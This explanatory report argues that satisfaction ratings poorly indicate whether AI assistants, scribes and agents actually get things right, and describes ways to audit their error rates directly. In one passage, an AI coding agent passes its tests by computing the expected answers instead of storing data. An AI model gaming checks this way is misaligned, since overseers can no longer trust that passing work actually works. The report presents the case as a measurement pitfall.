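The 57.5% failure rate among satisfying conversations means little without the overall failure rate. If 90% of all the conversations had failed, satisfaction would have been a useful sign of success. But the satisfying conversations failed as often as the rest. The panel was satisfied with 27% of the successful conversations and 27% of the failed ones, a likelihood ratio of 1, so its satisfaction gave no reason to change one's estimate of whether the agent had done the job.

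The AUC was 0.44, slightly worse than guessing. The correlation between satisfaction and success was also slightly negative, at −0.147. With 150 conversations, its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.30 to 0.01, which almost rules out a useful positive correlation in this set.

The panel also rated helpfulness, clarity, respect and whether they would return, but none of these ratings predicted success. Of the conversations rated at least 5 for helpfulness, 63% had failed.

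In one conversation, a customer wanted all his pending T-shirt orders changed to a small purple v-neck. The agent confirmed his identity, listed the options and told him it had made both changes, but it had left one order unchanged. The panel gave the conversation 5.5 out of 7. The program counted it as a failure, even though 12 of the agent's 13 actions were correct. Some of the mismatch may therefore come from strict marking, since a person could reasonably be fairly satisfied with a mostly completed job.

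The study's design probably also weakened the link between satisfaction and success. Bodhwani and colleagues told the panel to rate "the feeling of being served, not the mechanics", and warned them that an agent could feel great to a customer without solving the problem. The raters were also reading somebody else's conversation. A real customer finds out about the mistake when the wrong T-shirt arrives, so the company might learn more from a survey sent a week later. The result applies best to ratings given as soon as a chat ends, before the customer can learn what the agent did.

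The researchers also looked at maths tutoring, using ratings and marks from another study. Of 31 conversations that people had rated at least 8 out of 10, 12 contained a wrong answer. In one, which a person rated 10 out of 10, 11 players each passed a ball to every other player three times, and the tutor gave the total as 165 passes instead of 330. This confirms that people can be very satisfied with wrong answers, but whether their satisfaction was informative depends on how often the lower-rated conversations were wrong.

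### A broken agent that people liked

The 150 conversations came from 12 versions of one agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Bodhwani and colleagues deliberately impaired four of them. Three could write only very short messages, which were often cut off, and the fourth had to stop after six steps, usually before completing the customer's request.

| Versions | Tasks completed | Average human satisfaction (1–7) |
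|---|---|---|
| Three good versions | 66% | 3.8 |
| Five medium versions | 64% | 4.4 |
| Three with very short messages | 7% | 2.9 |
| One stopped after six steps | 0% | 4.6 |

The version that stopped after six steps completed no tasks, yet people rated it higher than 10 of the other 11 versions. Each of its messages read well, and nothing in them showed that it would never finish the work.

The three versions with broken messages got the three lowest satisfaction scores of the 12 in Bodhwani and colleagues' study. Raters therefore noticed more than the paper suggests when it describes satisfaction as nearly flat while performance collapsed. They caught a fault that was visible on the page but missed a hidden one. Each version's average rests on only about a dozen conversations, so the exact scores are uncertain.

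A simple automatic check of whether each conversation had reached its end would have caught the six-step fault. It wouldn't have helped much with ordinary agents, because 96.5% of failures in a larger set of conversations from the same study came from conversations that had ended normally.

### What a better-informed judge could tell

That larger set contained about 3,700 conversations with 25 agents, built on models from six companies. Bodhwani and colleagues had an AI model rate the conversations in two ways. In one, it saw only the chat and rated how the service felt, as a customer would. In the other, it saw the customer's goal and every action the agent took, and was told to prioritize following company policy and completing the task.

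| What the AI judge saw | Failure rate among conversations it approved | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| The chat only | 32.7% | 0.49 |
| The chat, the goal and the agent's actions | 20.0% | 0.73 |

Overall, 40.2% of these conversations failed, so those the better-informed judge approved failed about half as often. Comparing the judge's 20% directly with the human panel's 57.5% would exaggerate the judge's advantage, because the panel's figure comes from a different and harder set of conversations. On what appear to be the panel's 150 conversations, 47.6% of those the judge approved had failed. That is better than the panel's result, but the likelihood ratio is only about 1.5, compared with about 2.7 in the larger set. The judge also gave the T-shirt conversation 7 out of 7.

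The researchers conclude that an evaluator's reliability depends on the evidence it has, not on how capable it is. The results fit this explanation but don't establish it, because the judge's instructions changed along with the evidence. People who could see the agent's actions and were told to look for mistakes might also have done much better than this panel.

### Comparing whole tools

A manager choosing between tools compares average scores, which can be informative even when single ratings aren't. The chat-only AI judge gave the worse agent the higher average satisfaction score in only about 10% of pairs when the agents' success rates differed by at least ten percentage points, and in about 30% when the difference was smaller.

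This is much more favourable to satisfaction scores than the study's headline result. One likely reason is that more capable models tend to write better messages and complete more tasks, so message quality and task completion rise together across a wide range of models. That pattern can fail when a developer changes one without the other, as in the six-step version. The averages also came from an AI model imitating a customer, and people might rank the agents differently.

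Users' ratings don't always separate leading products. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed 388 people in late 2025 about the AI chat assistants they used. Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek received statistically indistinguishable satisfaction scores, although their results on standard tests differed. Claude and DeepSeek each had fewer than 60 users in the main sample, so the survey could have missed a modest difference. Users may also have had little need for the abilities on which the products differed.

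The difference was larger between two groups of ChatGPT users. Those who had started with ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher, on a five-point scale, than those who had come from a competitor. The two groups may have used it for different work, but a gap that large suggests that satisfaction depends heavily on what people are used to. Awan and colleagues recruited mostly through online technology communities and did not measure accuracy. Users often complained about false information, but their satisfaction scores can't show which assistant produced the least of it.

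### A clinical assistant in Portugal

DR. INFO is an AI assistant that answers doctors' questions by searching medical sources and citing them. *DR. INFO at the Point of Care* (Corga da Silva, Romano and colleagues, 2026) describes an October 2025 pilot in which 25 physicians and four medical students used it for five working days. All the researchers worked for its developer.

Each day, participants said how far they agreed that DR. INFO had saved them time and had helped them improve their clinical decisions. The averages were 4.27 and 4.16 out of 5. At the end, the researchers asked how likely they were to recommend it to a colleague, from 0 to 10, and calculated a Net Promoter Score:

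Net Promoter Score = percentage answering 9 or 10 − percentage answering 0 to 6

Thirteen people answered 9 or 10, three answered 7 or 8, and nobody answered lower, which gives a score of 81. The other 13 participants did not answer. If they had all chosen 7 or 8, the score would have been 45, and if they had all chosen 6 or lower, it would have been zero. Corga da Silva and colleagues report all three figures. The daily ratings of people who skipped the final questionnaire were similar to everyone else's, which makes the lowest figure unlikely.

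Nobody checked whether the answers DR. INFO gave during the pilot were right. Corga da Silva and colleagues call this the study's most significant limitation and say that physicians' satisfaction isn't evidence of clinical correctness.

A separate evaluation does provide some evidence that DR. INFO was good. The tool scored 0.68 on 1,000 difficult cases from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic medical conversations, compared with 0.40 to 0.46 for GPT-5. But HealthBench combines accuracy with other qualities, such as completeness and communication, so a score of 0.68 doesn't mean that 68% of the answers were right. Its cases also weren't the ones the Portuguese physicians asked about.

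The pilot's question about clinical decisions comes closest to addressing accuracy. A physician could answer it well if a test result confirmed or contradicted her decision the same day. Otherwise, a wrong answer from the tool that changed her mind could feel as helpful as a right one. Physicians most often used the tool for treatment advice and questions about diseases and possible diagnoses, and the consequences of decisions on these matters may take weeks to appear.

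Less experienced participants tended to give higher ratings. Medical students rated the help with decisions 4.75 on average, compared with 3.94 among attending physicians, although the overall trend with experience fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). Students may have benefited more because they knew less, or they may have missed more mistakes, and the ratings can't distinguish between these explanations.

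Of the 16 people who completed the pilot's final questionnaire, eight complained that DR. INFO was slow, six that its answers were too general and four that it misunderstood complex questions. In response, the developer has worked on its speed and made the other two complaints priorities. This is a sensible use of a survey, because users know when they are waiting too long. One person worried about whether the guidelines were current, but wrong answers were not among the recurring complaints. Either wrong answers were rare or the participants didn't notice them.

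### Copilot in the British civil service

In the last three months of 2024, 20,000 British government employees tried Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reported that participants saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 13 days a year. Users gave Copilot 7.7 out of 10 for satisfaction, and 82% said they would not want to go back to working without it.

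The figure of 26 minutes saved per day came from a survey question. People estimated how much time Copilot saved them by choosing a range, from less than five minutes to more than an hour. The Government Digital Service took the middle of each range and counted "more than an hour" as 60 minutes. It also collected usage data, but nobody timed the work or checked what Copilot produced.

The survey received 7,115 responses, from about 36% of licence holders. Respondents were probably keener on Copilot than the rest. Only 2% of them had never used it, whereas about 20% of licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. In the extreme case where non-respondents saved no time, the average saving would fall from 26 minutes to about nine.

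The Department for Work and Pensions ran a longer trial and also surveyed staff who didn't have Copilot. *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day, after adjusting for differences such as grade, job and enthusiasm for AI. It also listed "Quality of work improved" among its key findings.

The Department for Work and Pensions' evidence that Copilot improved the quality of work was that 73% of users said their work had improved, and that users rated the quality of their work about half a point higher than non-users did on a seven-point scale. The scale ran from "completely dissatisfied" to "completely satisfied", so the half-point difference is in how satisfied people were with their work. Surveying non-users was an improvement on the cross-government trial, because biases common to both groups should cancel out, but Copilot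 could still make people like their work more without making it better. Licences went to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, who may have differed from other staff in ways the analysis missed. The department acknowledges that it relied on self-reports and that its adjustments may not have removed all the bias.

The Department for Business and Trade checked some work in its Copilot pilot, which gave the tool to 1,000 staff and asked them to keep diaries of what they used it for. Its report, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), draws on 300 of these diaries. Of the people who kept them, 72% were satisfied, fewer than 1% were dissatisfied, and 19% didn't answer.

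The department then watched 11 people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without. An analyst who didn't know who had used Copilot marked the results for accuracy from 1 to 5. The table shows those marks beside the diary ratings for similar tasks.

| Task | Satisfied, in diaries | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without | Minutes with Copilot | Minutes without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | At least 74% | 4.0 | 2.5 | 13 | 42 |
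| Writing emails | At least 74% | 4.3 | 4.0 | 8 | 8 |
| Analysing data in Excel | At least 74% | 1.5 | 2.7 | 25 | 21 |
| Making slides | 54% | 1.5 | 5.0 | 11 | 19 |

Satisfaction matched Copilot's performance on three of the four tasks. Staff liked it for summaries and emails, where it helped, and were much less happy with its slides, which were less accurate than the slides people made without it. The exception was data analysis. Most diary entries about it were positive, and the average reported saving was 0.6 hours per task, even after the department subtracted time spent on unused outputs and extra work. But in the observed sessions, people with Copilot took longer and made more mistakes.

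These results are only suggestive, because each average covers two or three people and one weak Excel user could have reversed the result. The same participants also did the data analysis and the slides in one session, so the two results aren't independent. The Department for Business and Trade warns readers to treat the observed tasks with caution, but it also cites them as a sign that bias had little effect on the time savings people reported. Eleven people are too few to support that conclusion, especially when the Excel results disagreed with the diaries.

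The evaluation concludes from the diaries and interviews that Copilot's outputs were "mostly accurate". In the diaries, 22% of people said they had seen Copilot present false or misleading information as fact, 43% said they had not, and most of the rest were unsure or didn't answer. These percentages count people rather than outputs, so someone who saw one false statement in three months counts the same as someone who saw one every day. The department also notes that some people may have been unable to recognise false information. The answers therefore can't establish that Copilot was mostly accurate, though it may well have been.

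The department also didn't find robust evidence that the time people saved had made them more productive, and colleagues without Copilot hadn't noticed any improvement. However, measuring productivity wasn't a main aim of the evaluation, so it collected little evidence either way.

After the trials, nine of the 12 participating organisations kept their licences, according to Microsoft, and the government expanded to 31,000 licences. The organisations may have had reasons beyond the surveys. Even without a measured error rate, keeping Copilot could be the right decision if staff mainly use it to draft emails that they read before sending. The case for keeping it is weaker for data analysis, where a wrong total is hard to spot by reading the output.

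### Medical scribes in Ontario

AI scribes listen to a conversation between a doctor and a patient and draft the medical notes. A scribe can save a doctor an hour a day and still record the wrong drug, so the doctor's satisfaction doesn't establish that the notes are accurate. Satisfaction is an especially tempting measure for these tools because doctors can notice after every visit that they are typing less.

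Ontario made a different mistake. Its procurement agency, Supply Ontario, did test the accuracy of AI scribes, but gave the results very little weight when deciding which companies to approve. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the agency chose 20 companies that doctors and clinics could buy from.

In the first stage, the companies themselves confirmed that they met requirements such as producing comprehensive notes. In the second, Supply Ontario gave them recordings of the same two simulated visits, and medical professionals assessed the notes their scribes produced. Among the 20 scribes that the agency went on to approve:

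- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- Nine made things up, such as a finding of "no masses" or a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned.
- Seventeen missed important details about the patient's mental health in at least one visit, and six did so in both.

The companies could score up to 530 points and needed 371 to pass. Accurate notes were worth at most 20 points, or 4% of the total, while a presence in Ontario was worth up to 159. There was no minimum score for accuracy. The approved companies averaged 405 points, including 12 for accuracy, so a company with the average scores would still have passed by 22 points if it had scored zero for accuracy.

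The test results give the share of scribes that made a certain kind of mistake at least once in two visits, not the share of notes or statements that were wrong. Real error rates could be higher or lower than the test suggests. All the scribes worked from the same recordings, so one unclear drug name might explain many of the 12 drug errors. But the companies produced the notes without supervision, and although they declared that they had not edited them, they could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result.

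Some critics of the audit objected to its age. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026) reports that the findings apply to tools in use through summer 2025 and that the technology is changing quickly. Will Falk, a consultant who has written about AI in Canadian healthcare, told Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) that it was already known that scribes from 2024 made things up. Newer products may be much better, which is a reason to test again, but that doesn't justify approving the older ones with so little regard for their results.

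Falk also argued, "Every serious deployment assumes clinician review of AI generated notes." The responsible minister, Stephen Crawford, said that medical practitioners would always review the notes before making a decision, according to 105.9 The Region's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool* (2026). This point is serious because patients are at risk mainly from the errors that remain after the doctor has read the notes. That number depends on how often the scribe makes errors and how often the doctor catches them, and the procurement test measured neither. Doctors may easily catch a wrong drug, since they remember what they prescribed. A missing detail is probably harder to catch because there is nothing on the page to question.

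Under official guidelines, Ontario's doctors were supposed to review the notes, but the AI scribes did not require them to confirm that they had. The Auditor General of Ontario recommended adding such a confirmation, and Supply Ontario agreed to look into it. This might encourage more doctors to read the notes, but confirmation wouldn't show how many errors they caught. Supply Ontario also agreed to set minimum scores in future AI purchases, but refused to give accuracy more weight, arguing that its mandatory and technical requirements together already gave it enough.

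Doctors who use AI scribes argue in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run* that the most significant finding was Supply Ontario's reliance on companies' claims about themselves, without independent verification. A company's statement that its notes are comprehensive has the same weakness as a user's rating, because neither requires anyone to compare the notes with what happened during the appointment, and the company has a stronger reason than the user to overstate the notes' quality.

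### Why organisations use surveys

Surveys take less work than observing people use a tool. The Government Digital Service collected 7,115 responses with one questionnaire. To observe 11 people, the Department for Business and Trade had to invent tasks, prepare materials, write marking schemes, sit with each participant and have a second analyst mark the work.

Satisfaction scores are also quick to collect, which matters when the tool keeps changing. Companies frequently adjust the models and instructions behind their customer-service agents, and Bodhwani and colleagues note that a controlled study with people would be far too slow to repeat for every version. Copilot gained new features during the cross-government trial. Critics of the Ontario audit pointed out that by the time a careful accuracy test is published, the product it describes may no longer be on sale.

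Some tasks also have no ready-made correct answer to compare the output against. Two good emails about the same meeting can share almost no sentences, and asking the sender whether she liked the draft is easier than deciding what counts as an error.

Often, though, organisations ask about people's experience because that is what they want to know. Corga da Silva and colleagues cite American figures showing that physicians work almost 58 hours a week, spend less than half of that in direct patient care, and have a burnout rate of 43%. A tool that relieved some of this pressure would be valuable, and asking physicians is the natural way to find out whether it does. In the Department for Business and Trade's pilot, neurodivergent staff were more likely than others to recommend Copilot, and one with ADHD said it had "levelled the playing field", a benefit that an accuracy test would not have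 measured.

Problems arise when an organisation uses the answer to one of these questions to answer another. The Department for Work and Pensions asked people how satisfied they were with their work, then reported that the quality of that work had improved. AI developers have done similar things. OpenAI gave users' approval more weight than testers' doubts before releasing a GPT-4o update that it later withdrew, and Anthropic relied on a staff survey in a risk assessment.

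Checking a tool's output can also be easier than it first appears. Staff in the Department for Business and Trade used Copilot most often to transcribe or summarise meetings, which accounted for 234 of the 1,424 uses in their diaries. The department left this out of its observed tasks because it didn't think an observed test was feasible. Supply Ontario had managed to test a very similar task by giving every product the same two recordings and having experts read the results.

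## Measuring error rates directly, and what ratings can add

The contract firm can check its assistant more easily than Supply Ontario could check AI scribes, because it already has the assistant's summaries and the contracts they summarize. Its lawyers can estimate the error rate that management tried to infer from a survey by comparing a random sample of summaries with the contracts.

Such checks do find errors in tools that managers trust. Gaetano (2026), in *84% of execs trust AI is accurate*, also reports that 26% of executives said internal audits had found AI errors that reached the board or people outside the organisation. The two percentages are compatible, since a tool that is usually right still makes some mistakes, and neither is an error rate.

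### A sampled audit

The firm first has to decide what counts as an error, and whether to count wrong clauses or wrong summaries. If the assistant misreads 1% of clauses and its errors are unrelated, about 10% of ten-clause summaries will contain at least one error. The firm should also decide in advance how serious each kind of error is, so that a misspelt company name doesn't count the same as a missing notice period.

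A firm must also choose whether to audit the assistant's drafts or the work after lawyers have corrected it. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The lower figure reflects the reviewers' corrections as well as the tool's performance, so a firm that wants to know how reliable its assistant is needs to audit the drafts.

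Next, the firm lists every summary from the period and has a computer pick some at random. The list should include summaries that lawyers threw away, which may be the worst ones. Asking lawyers to send in examples instead would miss the errors they haven't noticed.

The people who check the sample should not know who used each summary, how that person rated it or whether anyone complained. If the firm is comparing two tools, it should also hide which one produced each summary. Checkers should read the contract and list its important terms before they see the summary. Otherwise they may overlook omissions, which *For the record* describes as particularly hard to spot.

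The firm should report a range as well as a percentage. If checkers find 12 wrong summaries among 300, the estimated error rate is 4%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.3% to 6.9%. If three of the 12 errors are serious, the estimated rate of serious errors is 1%, with an interval of about 0.3% to 2.9%.

### How many outputs to check

Suppose the firm wants to show that fewer than 1% of summaries are wrong. If the true error rate were exactly 1%, the chance that a random sample of *n* summaries contained no errors would be 0.99^*n*. The firm needs a sample large enough to bring that chance down to 5%:

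n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) = 298.1

Rounding up gives 299. A clean sample of that size would be even less likely if the error rate were higher, so 299 correct summaries give 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. In general, a clean sample of *n* rules out error rates above about 3/*n* with the same confidence.

The firm can allow for some errors if it checks more summaries:

| Errors allowed | Summaries needed to show a rate below 1% |
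|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

It has to choose one of these plans before it starts. If it kept extending the sample after each error until the results looked good enough, a bad tool would have several chances to pass.

A good tool can also fail this test. An assistant with a true error rate of 0.5% would get through 299 summaries without a mistake only about 22% of the time, so failing doesn't prove that the rate is above 1%. If a 5% error rate is acceptable, 59 correct summaries are enough.

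Ordinary use is much weaker evidence than an audit, because users miss errors. Suppose a lawyer has used the assistant 100 times without noticing a mistake, and lawyers notice 20% of mistakes. The highest error rate compatible with her experience, at the same 95% confidence, comes from:

(1 − 0.2 × error rate)^100 = 0.05

Her experience therefore rules out only error rates above 14.8%. If she had caught every error, it would have ruled out rates above 3%. If she notices 20% of errors, she would need 1,497 uses without noticing one to match an audit that finds none in 299 uses.

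### Planting known errors

That calculation assumes a 20% detection rate, but an organisation can measure its own rate by planting errors and counting how many of them people catch.

PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a study by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care physicians handled 18 simulated patient messages. Each message came with an AI-drafted reply, and four of the replies contained errors. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to deal with the errors adequately. That puts the detection rate between 25% and 35%, though four errors are too few to represent everything that can go wrong in a reply.

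Suppose the contract firm plants 50 errors and its lawyers catch 15, a detection rate of 30%. If they notice 24 genuine errors over the same period, the estimated total is:

24 ÷ 0.30 = 80 genuine errors

So the lawyers have probably missed about 56 errors. This estimate is rough because only 50 errors were planted. The true detection rate could be from about 19% to 44%, which would put the total number of errors between about 55 and 126.

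The method works only if planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) describes a useful range of errors that researchers planted in scientific manuscripts to test AI reviewers. They changed a number in one place so that it contradicted another, strengthened claims beyond what the results supported, and reversed conclusions. A law firm could similarly change a notice period from 60 days to 90, or write that a client "must" do something when the contract says "may". It should also delete some important terms, since real summaries leave things out. Somebody has to remove every planted error before the summaries reach clients.

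### Comparing two reviewers

Two people can also check the same summaries separately. Suppose the first finds 30 errors, the second finds 20, and 12 errors appear on both lists. The second reviewer caught 12 of the first reviewer's 30, or 40%. If she catches 40% of all errors, the 20 she found imply a total of 50:

estimated total = 30 × 20 ÷ 12 = 50

Together, the reviewers found 38 different errors, so about 12 remain. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* applies it to deaths missing from both official and church records. To estimate the number missing from both sources, it multiplies the number found only in the first by the number found only in the second, then divides by the number found in both. For the reviewers' errors, that is 18 × 8 ÷ 12, which also gives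 12.

*"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) uses a version known as the Chapman estimate:

(30 + 1) × (20 + 1) ÷ (12 + 1) − 1 = 49.1

It also describes how software engineers have used capture–recapture to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection. Briand and colleagues tested the approach on four documents, each with 15 to 29 planted defects, so they could compare the estimates with the true totals. The contract firm could also plant errors to check its capture–recapture estimates.

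The calculation assumes that the reviewers are independent, meaning that one reviewer is no more or less likely to find an error that the other has found. That is often false, because some errors are easier to spot than others, and when reviewers tend to find the same errors, the estimate is too low. Suppose the summaries contain 80 errors, including 30 that only a tax specialist would recognise, and neither reviewer is one. They could still find 30 and 20 errors, with 12 in common, and estimate a total of 50.

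When the reviewers tend to find different errors, the estimate is too high. If one concentrates on dates and the other on definitions, they might have only six errors in common, which would double the estimate from 50 to 100. But two lawyers with similar training seem more likely to find the same errors, which makes the estimate too low, so the firm should treat 50 as a probable minimum.

Two lists aren't enough to show whether the lists depend on each other. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* quotes a warning that nobody can directly test the assumptions. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources, because assessing dependence requires an additional one. More elaborate methods help but don't reliably remove bias. *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology* compares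 five of them in eight simulated scenarios, and none was unbiased in all eight.

The firm can reduce the dependence by keeping reviewers apart until both have finished and by choosing people with different expertise. The Philippine study merged two official sources that relied heavily on each other, then compared the result with the church records. By the same reasoning, two lawyers who discuss each summary should count as one reviewer. The firm should also record which errors each reviewer found. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) explains that estimates should be more precise when researchers know which defects both inspectors detected.

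### Problems with objective measures

An audit or test can be misleading too. Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, describes an AI coding agent that made a simple database about six times faster. The new version passed its tests but had stopped storing data. The test data followed a predictable pattern, so the program could calculate each expected answer without saving anything. The written requirements didn't say the database had to store whatever users gave it, and the test data didn't resemble what real users might enter.

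The contract firm faces a milder version of this problem if it tests its assistant only on standard leases. A random sample of its actual work avoids this, but only for the work the firm does now. If it later uses the assistant for employment contracts, it will need a new sample.

Developers often compare models using public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Once most leading models score close to the maximum, a benchmark can no longer separate them or detect further improvement. Anthropic turned to its survey of 16 staff partly because its models had outgrown many of its automated tests. METR adds that benchmark results often overstate what models can do in practice, and that benchmarks may cover only tasks that are easy to grade.

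Grading mistakes matter most when a tool makes few errors. Suppose a checker catches every error but wrongly marks 2% of correct summaries as errors. A tool that is wrong 1% of the time will appear wrong about 3% of the time, and most of its apparent errors will be the checker's mistakes. A second expert should therefore review each apparent error. If checkers also miss errors, the measured rate may be too low, so it helps to have two of them check at least part of the sample.

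If a lawyer needs half an hour to compare a summary with its contract, checking 299 summaries will take about 150 hours. The result also applies only to the version of the assistant that was tested. Bodhwani and colleagues, who used a program to check whether AI customer-service agents had completed their tasks, recommend repeating such checks when the agent's configuration changes, not on a fixed schedule. A firm whose vendor updates the assistant every month can't realistically run a full audit each time, but it could check a small sample after each update and a larger one if that sample or users' complaints suggest a problem.

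### What ratings do well

Ratings are well suited to questions about people's experience. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, many clinicians felt less burdened when AI drafted their replies to patients, although measured time savings were inconsistent. Both findings can be true, because correcting a draft may be less tiring than writing a reply but take just as long.

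Surveys can also measure willingness to use a tool, but usage records are a valuable check on the answers. The same review found that clinicians in real-world pilots rarely used the drafting functions and had to edit nearly all the drafts they used.

Reports of specific failures are more useful than general ratings because somebody can check them. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians often corrected details such as names, drug doses and test results. A developer could use those corrections to decide what to fix first. But clinicians also turned paragraphs into lists and cut repetition, so the number of edits is not a count of errors. The contract firm could ask lawyers to mark any clause the assistant got wrong and explain the error.

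METR still recommends surveys, even though its own trial found that developers badly misjudged AI's effect on their speed. It regards them as a "flawed but useful complement" to other evidence about what AI can do:

| Evidence | Advantages | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Standardised and easy to repeat | May not reflect real work, and can cover a narrow range of tasks |
| Randomised trials | Carefully controlled | Very expensive, and can be hard to relate to the question of interest |
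| Data from wide use | Large, fairly cheap and varied | People choose when to use AI, which makes comparisons difficult |
| Surveys | Cheap, broad and easy to run inside AI companies | People struggle to answer complex numerical questions accurately |

METR argues that these sources have different weaknesses, so a survey can fill gaps that the others leave. Trials may become more expensive as AI improves, because doing the same tasks without it will take relatively more effort. Some questions, such as which recent ability most impressed people, are hard to answer without asking them.

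To improve the surveys, METR recommends defining the central question carefully and asking managers or productivity researchers, not just the people doing the work. That advice is about measuring productivity, and managers may be worse placed than their staff to judge error rates because they usually see fewer of the tool's outputs. METR also wants to survey the same people repeatedly. Its respondents predicted how much value AI would add by March 2027, so METR could survey them again then and compare their answers with their predictions.

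### Making ratings testable

Most staff surveys can't be proved wrong, because "fairly confident" doesn't commit anyone to a prediction. The firm can change that by asking lawyers for the probability that each summary is correct, before anyone checks it. After the audit, it can score their answers with the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

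The outcome is 1 if the summary was correct and 0 if it was wrong. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Anna and Ben, the two imaginary users from the start, each rated six correct answers and four wrong ones. Anna's score is:

(6 × (0.9 − 1)² + 4 × (0.8 − 0)²) ÷ 10 = 0.262

The table adds a third user, Clara, who is usually confident in correct answers and doubtful about wrong ones.

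| User | Rating of each correct answer | Rating of each wrong answer | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 90% | 80% | 0.262 |
| Ben | 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| Clara | 80% | 30% | 0.060 |

Ben's Brier score of 0.24 is what anyone would get by stating the tool's overall accuracy every time, so it is a good benchmark for the others. Clara scores far better. Anna scores slightly worse than Ben, even though her ratings separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, because her overconfidence in the wrong ones greatly worsens her score. The firm should therefore look at calibration and discrimination separately before dismissing her ratings.

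The Brier score, where lower is better, also rewards honesty. If a lawyer believes a summary has a 70% chance of being correct, she can expect a score of 0.21 if she says 70% and 0.25 if she says 90%. This incentive to be honest holds only if her sole aim is a good score, not pleasing the partner who chose the assistant.

Such ratings can make an audit more efficient. Suppose lawyers rate 1,000 summaries and give 200 of them less than an 80% chance of being correct. The firm checks 100 of these at random and finds 20 errors, then checks 100 of the other 800 and finds three. The overall error rate is:

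(0.2 × 20%) + (0.8 × 3%) = 6.4%

Dividing 23 errors by 200 summaries would give 11.5%, which overstates the error rate because the firm checked more of the doubtful summaries. A random sample of 200 would have contained about 13 errors, so the ratings helped the firm find more errors for the same effort. But it still had to check some summaries that the lawyers trusted, because on these figures that group contained about 24 of the 64 errors.

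### What official guidance asks buyers to obtain

Health authorities have published some of the most specific guidance, largely because AI scribes have spread quickly. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, now in its second version, tells buyers to clarify what evidence a supplier has on accuracy, including validation of the rate of errors and omissions by prospective users such as clinicians. A buyer should ask how those users arrived at the rate, since comparing notes with recordings would provide much better evidence than estimating from memory.

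NHS England also tells organisations to keep auditing clinical notes after they start using a scribe. They should collect and analyse monitoring data independently of the manufacturer, and can compare the performance they observe with that reported to them. They should also confirm that the product works well for people with different accents. Clinicians must review and approve the notes, but NHS England doesn't treat that as a substitute for auditing.

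NHS England's registry of suppliers offers less assurance than its guidance. Suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England makes only preliminary checks that applications are complete. Suppliers must provide evidence of benefit in the NHS, but according to the notice on Find a Tender, the British government's procurement website, this can be case studies or reports. A supplier could presumably submit a case study about how much doctors liked the product. A scribe's listing on the registry therefore doesn't show how often it makes errors.

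The Auditor General of Ontario recommended that Supply Ontario require live demonstrations of AI systems in future purchases, and that it ask for bias test results or run its own tests. According to the C.D. Howe Institute, the Auditor General's office follows up on its recommendations after two years and again after five, but buyers need to find out sooner than that whether a product has changed.

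Australia relies partly on medical device law. Its regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), regards a scribe as likely to be a medical device if, for example, it suggests diagnoses or treatments. Suppliers must then register it unless it is exempt. For software that uses AI, the regulator requires evidence about testing, clinical performance, how representative the data are, and how the supplier manages changes in the model's performance over time, according to *Healthcare software*, a guide by the law firm Clayton Utz. The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (2026) reports that in 2026, after a year-long review, the regulator began action against suppliers who had sold such scribes without approval. A scribe that isn't a medical device doesn't have to meet these requirements, so its buyers have to ask for the evidence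 themselves.

The contract firm can likewise ask how many summaries its vendor checked, who checked them and against what, what counted as an error, what kinds of contract the sample included, and which version of the assistant was tested. It can then audit a sample of its own contracts to see whether the vendor's figure holds for them.
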